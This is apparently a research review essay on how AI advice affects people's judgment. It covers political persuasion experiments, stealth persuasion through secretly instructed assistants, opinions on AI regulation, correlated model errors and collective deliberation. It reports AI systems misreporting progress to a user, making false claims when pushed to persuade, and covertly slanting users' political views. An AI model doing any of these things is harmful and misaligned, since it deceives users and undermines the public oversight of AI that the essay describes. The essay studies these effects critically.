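Taking advice from AI would most plausibly weaken independent judgment by making people less persistent. Following a complicated dispute takes effort, and people who are used to instant answers may give up sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that each quick answer changes people's sense of how long thinking should take, so working without AI feels harder than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. Both ideas would apply to politics as well as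 arithmetic. However, the experiments tested people on the same type of problem they had just practiced, so they don't show that a loss of persistence spreads to other tasks. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, discussing personal problems with a sycophantic AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, which is some evidence against a general decline.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people became better at rejecting wrong answers when they earned money for being right and learned of their mistakes immediately. Voters have neither advantage, since a single vote almost never decides an election and a person may wait years to find out whether a law worked, or never find out. If the ability to reject wrong answers depends on incentives and feedback, it should be weaker on public questions than on a paid puzzle.

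On the other hand, the participants had only one source to consult. On a public question, people also hear from journalists, opposing parties and relatives, many of whom are eager to point out mistakes. Voters also relied on others long before chatbots existed. Someone who used to copy a newspaper's recommendations and now copies an AI's is no less independent, and may be better informed. But on questions about AI itself, the adviser may be the product under scrutiny, or come from the company that a proposed law would restrain. People who can't tell when to doubt an AI are then least protected on the subject where oversight most depends on their judgment. The same applies to professionals who supervise AI agents at work.

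Beacock and colleagues found both carelessness and caution among heavy users. A chatbot promised one business owner a presentation for investors and repeatedly told her it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed to deliver, but she kept using it. A medical student who received a made-up figure while seeking investment advice said he had never trusted the chatbot, but he hadn't noticed the error until well into the conversation. Yet most of the 51 users were skeptical about AI's effects on society despite relying on it every day, and some worried about lost jobs or even human extinction. But few felt they had gained any power over institutions, and one said "I can't stop it" about AI's effects on society.

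## How far a familiar AI can change political beliefs

People who accept an AI's wrong answers to puzzles may also accept its political arguments. This would matter for oversight if someone could use a trusted AI to turn many people against a law that would restrain AI companies, for example. The persuasion could be overt, in a conversation openly devoted to changing someone's view, or stealthy, with arguments slipped into ordinary use. A user who asks for help with a household budget, for instance, might also get an argument for lower taxes.

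Overt persuasion works well in experiments. Stealth persuasion, which is closer to what a familiar assistant could do to its users every day, had a much weaker effect in a two-month field experiment.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of overt persuasion, which covered 19 language models, 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

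The number of factual claims models made explained much of the difference in how persuasive they were. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to use some techniques that political campaigners value, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling it to persuade.

Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to compare at least 12 draft replies at each turn and pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help or permission of a leading AI company.

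The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the accuracy of a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to rely on information. The combination of methods that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, and not reliably less.

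Chatbots can also change how people say they will vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that favored one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The Spokesman-Review reports that about one voter in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that this effect also depended on facts, falling by more than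 half when the chatbot could not use them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions.

All these experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Participants agreed to discuss politics for pay, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside these experiments, people can close the chat window or never raise the subject.

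### From opinions to signatures

A change of opinion may have no consequences if nobody acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models urged some participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address on a separate website. The participants urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than those who had talked to an AI about something neutral.

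Versions of the AI that changed opinions more did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signing was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Arguing from facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI combine every strategy. The experiments compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate relationship. The correlations also do not show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

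Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did. This suggests that the people who signed often had not been persuaded. An AI could therefore affect politics without changing many minds, by getting one side's existing supporters to act while the other side's do not. Legislators who receive thousands of messages about an AI bill would find it hard to tell this from a shift in public opinion. However, the experiments did not test anything more demanding than signing a petition, which takes only a few minutes.

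### Eight weeks with a quiet advocate

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a subtler attempt could change political views.

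Researchers built a chatbot with most of the features of ChatGPT or Claude and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, participants got used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking political claims. People who already used another AI could give the chatbot a file describing their preferences. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over the month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

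Velez and colleagues then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but had one conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

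The secret instruction allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, for a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, money or taxes. If a participant had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. Each participant earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. It is also a more realistic subject for corporate persuasion than abortion or gun control, because AI companies have some interest in it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

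| | Stealth, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

*Results from Velez and colleagues. The word counts cover only conversations in which basic income came up.*

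The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The stealth effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the upper end of its margin of error was about 0.07 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

Velez and colleagues used two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, that had both shifted views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a separate experiment with overt conversations. The difference came from how the models could use their arguments rather than from any lack of persuasive ability.

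### Why assignment is not exposure

Four in ten people in the stealth group never came across basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, so Velez and colleagues added a news story about economics and some suggested topics to the app to give the subject more chances to come up. They gave these to all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even then, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. It hedged in some of those, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it clearly argued for its assigned side.

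The 0.034 figure is an average over everyone assigned to the stealth group, including people who never heard the argument. That makes it the right figure for estimating what a company would gain by adding such an instruction to its product, but it understates how much the argument changed the views of the people who heard it.

To estimate that second effect, Velez and colleagues divided the average by the share of people whom the instruction actually reached. Among those who answered the final survey, assignment to the stealth group raised the share who had heard the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction did nothing to anyone else, then

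average effect = 0.51 × effect on those reached

which makes the effect on those reached about 0.07 standard deviations. (The researchers' own figure is 0.068.) The calculation would go somewhat wrong if hedged mentions also changed people's minds, because it treats people who heard only those as unreached.

An effect of 0.07 is still only a fifth of that of the overt conversation, so rare exposure explains only part of the gap. The message was also short and unrelated to the user's task, and its effect may have faded quickly. Among people who had given the assistant an opening within a day of the final survey, the average effect of assignment was 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 for those with an opening in the last week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

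More exposure of the same type might not change people's views more. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first month to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to receive 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their views changed no more than the bottom third's did.

### What a confidant might change

The experiment provides little evidence about people who are emotionally attached to an AI. Participants had used the assistant for a month of paid tasks, so it was familiar to them but not a confidant. Those who trusted it more before the stealth period did shift more (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance. Trusting an assistant with a practical task, such as planning a trip, is also different from confiding in it about a divorce.

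The experiment also covered only one policy, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. A company could instead tilt answers on many subjects at once, or favor certain sources when the assistant searches the web. The experiment did not test either approach, or a model trained specifically to persuade.

Heavy companion users may also give an AI more chances to influence their political views. In the Elon University survey, 11% of people who used AI socially, or about 3% of American adults online, had used it to explore who or what to vote for. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. But many people may each ask a few questions shortly before they vote. A survey in Britain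 found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had sought political information from a chatbot in the week before the 2024 election.

If the user raises the subject, the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues ran a pilot resembling this situation during the first month. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, about five times the later stealth effect and nearly half the overt one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared by nine weeks.

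The pilot is probably the better guide to how far a trusted AI could change political beliefs, because people who confide in an AI might discuss politics with it at length without suspecting a slant. But the researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they chose the topic for the participants.

For a rough estimate of the effect on an election, suppose that every chatbot favored the same candidate and that one in 25 people who consulted one switched their vote, as in the American experiment. If 3% of voters consulted a chatbot, about 12 votes in every 10,000 would change. If 13% did, about 52 would. Either shift could decide a very close election, but neither amounts to control over what the public believes. A hidden slant would probably change fewer votes than open advocacy did in the experiment, unless repeated conversations or a personal bond made up the difference.

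### Whether warmth and personal knowledge persuade

Most experiments so far suggest that an AI does not become more persuasive by adapting to its user. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that a companion's ability to adapt to its user's personality and tastes may increase its influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the user added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect across three methods of personalization, and no method added more than one point. The information included people's initial views, their reasons, and details such as age and party. Lin and colleagues at first identified personalization as the most effective strategy in their conversations, but when they ran a further experiment with a group that received no personalized answers, the difference was not significant.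 These results conflict somewhat with another experiment, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had personal details about its opponents.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews these findings and also tests warmth. In the study, 407 people in Britain read a recommendation from experts on a flood-defense budget for an invented city, decided whether to approve it, and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Some assistants greeted participants warmly, praised their questions and used emojis. Some explained the issue through the participant's job or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither.

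The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts most. Warmth and personal references each weakened that effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when used alone, but an assistant that used both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% sided with the AI over the experts and rejected it after the conversation, even when the assistant made no effort to befriend them. The assistant's style made no detectable difference to that decision.

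Emojis and compliments may also put some people off. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women rated chatbots that behaved like companions as less likable and less trustworthy, while men's ratings did not change significantly. But a friendly manner toward a stranger is a weak substitute for a relationship. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some versions of the AI had information from earlier conversations or from the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and others had neither. Repeated contact changed how close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, more than this personal information did. Someone could therefore grow attached to an assistant that has no memory of them.

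Nobody appears to have tested whether that attachment makes political arguments more persuasive. A trial could give people a warm or a cool AI for several months, as Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks, and then have every version make the same case for the same policy. The evidence so far shows that AI can change beliefs, but not that emotional reliance makes people easier to persuade. The argument connecting relational harm with political influence depends on that second claim.

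### When people notice the persuasion

In the stealth experiment, people found even the restrained assistant slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 standard deviations each. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not trust it any less or send it noticeably fewer messages during the eight weeks. A company that used its assistant to persuade people would risk annoying some customers, but the experiment gives little reason to expect many to leave.

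Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political outreach. Participants rated outreach as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it openly aimed to persuade, and when it would be conducted by an AI chatbot rather than a human campaigner. Both also reduced their trust in the organization responsible. Participants were judging conversations they had not had, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have resisted the arguments.

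Knowing that the source is an AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive its arguments are. Researchers who tested this with conspiracy theories found little evidence that the AI's identity as a source drove its persuasiveness (*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Tech Policy Press). Casting doubt on its reliability has more effect. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest of several messages about possible bias in chatbots made a chatbot 28% less persuasive on economic policy. Orchinik and Rand (2026) also found that a short general warning before the conversation gave people some protection (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*).

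Researchers gave these warnings just before people talked to an unfamiliar chatbot. People may pay less attention to a warning about an AI they have confided in for a year, much as they might discount criticism of a friend. This is untested, but it matters for oversight because warnings are among the cheapest measures a regulator could require.

Regulators need not rely on users to notice stealth persuasion because, as Velez and colleagues point out, it has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies. Independent auditors could send a model the same questions every week and check whether its answers had begun to lean in one direction. The slant would be harder to detect if a company applied it only to selected users' conversations.

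### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had described in their own words. The effects in their two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations by one measure. These are unusually large, because corrections tend to have modest effects and often fail with committed believers. Later results are smaller but still substantial. Velez and colleagues cite an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

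Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans and removed possible explanations one at a time. Participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only those who rated it at least 50. The standard version of the AI answered their reasons with evidence. Other versions told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, gave replies about half as long, or aimed to inform people without persuading them.

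None of those changes made much difference. A single message that addressed the person's own reasons also worked. The effect fell substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoning. More factual argument in the replies was associated with larger changes in belief, but building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy were not.

This is good news for oversight in one respect, because many people who strongly hold a mistaken belief will still respond to evidence that addresses their particular reasons, and an AI can offer that to millions of people. It also suggests that an AI can help people without being their friend. Costello and colleagues think humans might do equally well if they had the same evidence at hand, but few people have it for every theory they might encounter.

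But an AI that persuades by supplying information can mislead people when that information is wrong or incomplete. A chatbot could talk someone out of believing that an AI company has hidden a dangerous fault just as fluently whether the belief is true or a baseless rumor, especially if it had only the company's version of events. The experiments on conspiracy theories mostly avoid this problem because they concern popular theories that plenty of public evidence contradicts. Early warnings about a new technology seldom come with that much evidence.

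### Opinions about AI itself

No published experiment seems to have measured whether a chatbot's arguments about how governments should regulate chatbots change people's real views on AI policy. That would be the most relevant test for oversight. In one part of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants debated invented proposals for regulating language models, each with different effects on public trust and the speed of development. But they were playing roles, so agreeing to a proposal didn't necessarily mean believing in it.

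Views on AI risk seem open to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book on the danger of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. The speakers were human, the audience had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the size of the change is weak evidence about the wider public. The difference between newcomers and experts still fits the general finding that people are easier to persuade on subjects they haven't thought much about.

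AI policy is probably more like basic income in this respect than like a presidential election. Chatbots would also have more chances to influence people's views on it, because people often ask them about AI. The company that sets a chatbot's instructions has a direct interest in the answers. Models may also slant their answers on AI regulation without anyone intending it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, people's views shifted in a particular direction even when the researchers had given the AI no side to argue.

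The stealth experiment is slightly reassuring. Participants heard arguments about basic income, a policy often linked to AI, for eight weeks, and their attitudes toward AI in general did not change detectably. But the assistant was not trying to change those attitudes. A better test would repeat the experiment with a real proposal for regulating AI, such as requiring a license to train the most powerful models, and include people who already talk to an AI every day about their private lives.

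## What shared reliance on AI does to collective deliberation

An AI can mislead a group even if it has no hidden slant and its users feel no attachment to it. If many people ask the same AI the same question and it answers wrongly, they will tend to make the same mistake. Groups can often withstand their members' mistakes because different people make different ones, which partly cancel out when the group votes or argues. Mistakes that everyone takes from one source don't cancel out. The fifth step of the chain, in which groups reason worse, therefore depends on both how many errors each person makes and how similar AI makes those errors.

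### Why a crowd can beat its members

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes his result as the first and simplest of its kind. It covers a majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter being wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right, and a very large group is almost certain to be.

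Suppose 101 people vote on whether an AI company's safety claims are true, and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average about 40 of them will be wrong, but the majority will be wrong only if at least 51 are. If their errors are independent, this happens about 2% of the time.

Now suppose 50 of them copy an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each copier becomes more accurate. But when the AI is wrong, all 50 are wrong, and the correct side can win only if the other 51 people all get it right, which almost never happens. The majority is therefore right only about 80% of the time. If just 20 people copy the AI, the majority is still right almost every time the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, the correct side needs 51 votes from the other 81 people and gets them about a third of the time, so the majority is right about 87% of the time overall (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.33).

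| How the 101 people decide | Average person right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 60% | 98% |
| 20 copy one AI that is right 80% of the time | 64% | 87% |
| 50 copy one AI that is right 80% of the time | 70% | 80% |
| 50 copy one AI that is right 99% of the time | 79% | 99% |
| 50 divide equally among five AIs, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 70% | 97% |

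*Invented figures. Everyone who does not copy an AI is right 60% of the time, independently of the others.*

Copying the AI helps when it is more accurate than the independent crowd would have been, which in this example means being right more than about 98% of the time. The threshold is much lower for a small committee. It takes about 17 independent people, each right 60% of the time, to match an AI that is right 80% of the time, so a committee of five such people would do better to follow the AI.

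In a very large electorate, the danger begins at a definite point. If independent voters are right with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the electorate copies an AI that is wrong, the correct side receives (1 − *f*)*p* of the votes. It keeps its majority only if

*f* < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

The limit is about 17% of voters for *p* = 0.6 and about 29% for *p* = 0.7. A public whose members judge better on their own can therefore withstand more copying, so weaker individual judgment would make shared reliance more dangerous.

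Real voters have never been independent, though. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two assumptions conflict. Voters who have all read the same good report are more likely to be right, but if the report is mistaken, they will be wrong together. The fair comparison is between AI and the sources people relied on before. If 50 of the 101 voters used to copy one newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to an AI that is right 80% of the time makes the majority more reliable. If they used to divide equally among five such newspapers with independent errors, the majority was right about 90% of the time, and the switch makes it less reliable.

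The same reasoning applies to friends. If people take a public question to a chatbot instead of their friends, they may all hear the same mistake rather than different ones. This could make a group's errors more alike even if the chatbot is better informed than any of the friends. But using AI only to look things up would have the same effect, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on emotional reliance.

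An AI's errors may be most systematic on questions about AI itself. A figure such as 80% is an average over many questions, and an AI can be excellent on medicine and tax law but tend to be wrong about its maker's products. If the AI in the example were right only 30% of the time about safety claims, 50 copiers would reduce the majority's accuracy on that subject from 98% to 30%. No published study seems to have measured whether models are less accurate on AI policy than on other subjects, so this is a conjecture.

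### Whether different models make different mistakes

The evidence suggests that different AIs' errors are far from independent. If they were independent, using several AIs would solve much of the problem, as the last row of the table shows.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error was the gap between the estimated probability and what happened. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together in exact proportion. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

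The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share a bias. Some events are unpredictable, and two perfect forecasters who both gave a coin toss a 50% chance of heads would miss by the same amount in the same direction every time. The human figures also come from other research, which may have used questions about more or less predictable events.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice exam question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models outvoting stronger ones may explain part of that gap.

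Switching to a model from another company reduces shared mistakes only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They inferred each model's judgment from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than who had built them. The paper also cites a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

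*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often, even when both are wrong. As AI improves, groups that rely on it may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. That could be a good trade for everyday questions but a bad one for rare, catastrophic errors, because people who share an error are less likely to notice it.

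Deliberation also depends on the range of reasons and ideas that people bring to it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Those scores are hard to interpret because answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Schaeffer and colleagues also found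 river metaphors in 80.5% of the 750 responses they collected, along with many rarer ideas, but neither study collected answers from people, who might also favor river metaphors. Different prompts made the models' answers more varied. A citizen can therefore get unusual objections to a proposal by asking a chatbot for them, but many people will take the first answer.

### Whether advice makes people think alike

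Similar models affect a group only if people adopt what they suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, ranging from forecasting the stock market to sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Each person did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary AI, a more sycophantic one, or none, and then made a final choice.

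The ordinary AI was sycophantic too, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and on tasks with a right answer it improved accuracy by 0.12. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the AI to push the two sides further apart. With the more sycophantic version, the two sides converged less, but they ended up no further apart than without AI.

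This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots shut each user in a private echo chamber. Its implications for the jury theorem are less clear. When two camps move toward each other because both have learned something true, that is what deliberation should achieve. But if the AI had been wrong, the same convergence would have led both camps to the same error. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between the camps, but not whether people's remaining errors had become more alike. People also grew more confident in their decisions, which could make a shared error harder to correct.

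AI can make people's reasons more alike, as well as their choices. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT produced texts that were much more similar to each other. At a public hearing, fifty letters that make the same three points give officials little more to consider than one letter would.

Even without AI, groups can become less accurate when their members' opinions converge. Spiro cites experiments by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) as evidence that seeing other people's estimates can make opinions less diverse and the crowd's combined estimate less accurate. In a 2010 model by the economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson, people repeatedly adjust their beliefs toward those of their neighbors, and the group arrives at the truth only if no one member keeps a large influence as the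 group grows. A chatbot that millions of people consult could have that kind of influence.

People also tend to overlook how closely their sources are related. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose someone consults five AIs that are each right 80% of the time. All five would be wrong together on about one question in 3,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in five if they shared every error, and the person couldn't tell which was the case just from seeing five matching answers.

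Some disagreement is therefore a healthy sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, though the majority would almost never be wrong. If the public saw such splits as proof of confusion, it might prefer a single confident AI and lose the only visible warning that the answer was in doubt.

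So far there is no sign that AI's errors have spread to skilled human forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts later moved toward what the models would have predicted, but no further than the growing evidence about each question could explain. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters also predicted these events much better than the models did, so they had little reason to copy the models.

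Spiro also compared which kinds of question models and people got wrong, and found that the two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT existed. The comparison covered only five categories, but it suggests that models learned some of their errors from people. If so, relying on AI would more often spread errors that were already common than introduce new ones.

### How checking can die out

A shared error does less damage if enough people check the AI's answers. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly face a task and can solve it alone, accept an AI's answer, or check that answer first. They choose by weighing how good they think the AI is against the effort each option takes. Checking reveals whether the AI was right. People who don't check form a more favorable impression of the AI, because some poor answers look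 better than they are.

Biswas then added social proof, which makes accepting answers unchecked more attractive when others are doing so. With a poor AI and hard tasks, people checked answers 29% of the time without social proof and 0.2% of the time when it was strongest. The score for harm from unchecked answers rose from 0.30 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone always accepted a completely wrong answer, even though neither the AI nor the people had become worse at the task.

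A simplified version of the model shows how a population can tip. Let *u* be the share of people who accept answers unchecked, *s* the strength of social proof, *c* the advantage of being careful, and θ how consistently people choose the option that seems better. The population settles where

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Two stable outcomes are possible only if θ*s* is above 4 and *c* lies in a middle range. With θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.3, for example, the same population could settle with either 7% or 93% of people accepting answers unchecked, depending on the share who did so at the start.

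In the full simulation, checking declined steadily as social proof grew, because differences between people smoothed out the sudden jump. Biswas expects the same in practice and points out that a gradual decline would be harder to notice.

Connecting people to one another made their trust in the AI more uniform but did not by itself make them rely on it more. Average trust hardly changed unless well-connected people spread their own opinions of the AI. When those people were the most distrustful at the start, overreliance fell.

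The most effective remedy in the model was letting people see others check. At a moderate level of social proof, people checked 4% of the time. Making checks highly visible raised this to 100%, but weaker versions of this remedy achieved only part of the increase. Weakening social proof raised the rate to 17%. Cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it only to 12%, because people still saw everyone else accepting answers.

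Biswas did not fit the model to data on real users, so these percentages are not forecasts. The mechanism seems most plausible in workplaces, where colleagues can see how others use AI. Other people rarely see someone confiding in a chatbot at night, so social proof should affect emotional reliance less unless people talk about it.

AI errors can also compound through feedback. In the model in *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026), people pass on what they learn from AI, and developers train the next AI partly on what people have written. Errors die out only if the amplification factor, the ratio of each round's error to the previous round's, is below 1. If each round leaves 90% of the previous error, about an eighth remains after 20 rounds. If each round adds 10%, the error grows almost sevenfold. Checking lowers the factor, and platforms that reward resharing raise it.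 Bos and Bosi assume a linear response to small errors and do not estimate the factor for any real society, so their model shows that errors could grow this way but not how close that danger is.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that combine people's beliefs and pass the result back to them. In the model, local systems, which learn from nearby people or a single topic, reliably improved learning. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject. A society that used many specialized AIs might therefore deliberate better than one where everyone asked the same general assistant.

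### When nobody adds to what everyone knows

A group can also lose the shared knowledge its members reason from. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. In their model, knowing the case has no value without the general knowledge needed to interpret it.

People usually acquire knowledge that helps them and knowledge that helps others at the same time. A programmer who finds the cause of a strange fault can repair her own system, and may also learn something that would help thousands of others. But she gains almost nothing from adding to shared knowledge, so she ignores that benefit when she decides how much effort to make. If an AI can tell her how to repair her system, she makes less effort and contributes less to shared knowledge. Each user may make better decisions today, but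 the shared knowledge that good decisions depend on is slowly lost.

The stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. If *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *n* is what people add in one period, and *d* is how fast the world changes, next period's stock *X*′ follows

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *n*) + *d*

With *d* = 1, a stock of 0.5 stays level only if people add another 0.5 each period. If they add nothing, it falls to 0.33 and then to 0.25.

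Whether the stock of general knowledge can disappear entirely depends first on how strongly people respond to incentives. When general knowledge is scarce, learning about one's own case is less rewarding, so people learn less and general knowledge becomes scarcer still. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 4%, and a 10% fall reduces it by about a third. Above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed to maintain a small stock, and the decline continues to zero. Below 4, more accurate AI still shrinks the stock, but the stock settles above zero.

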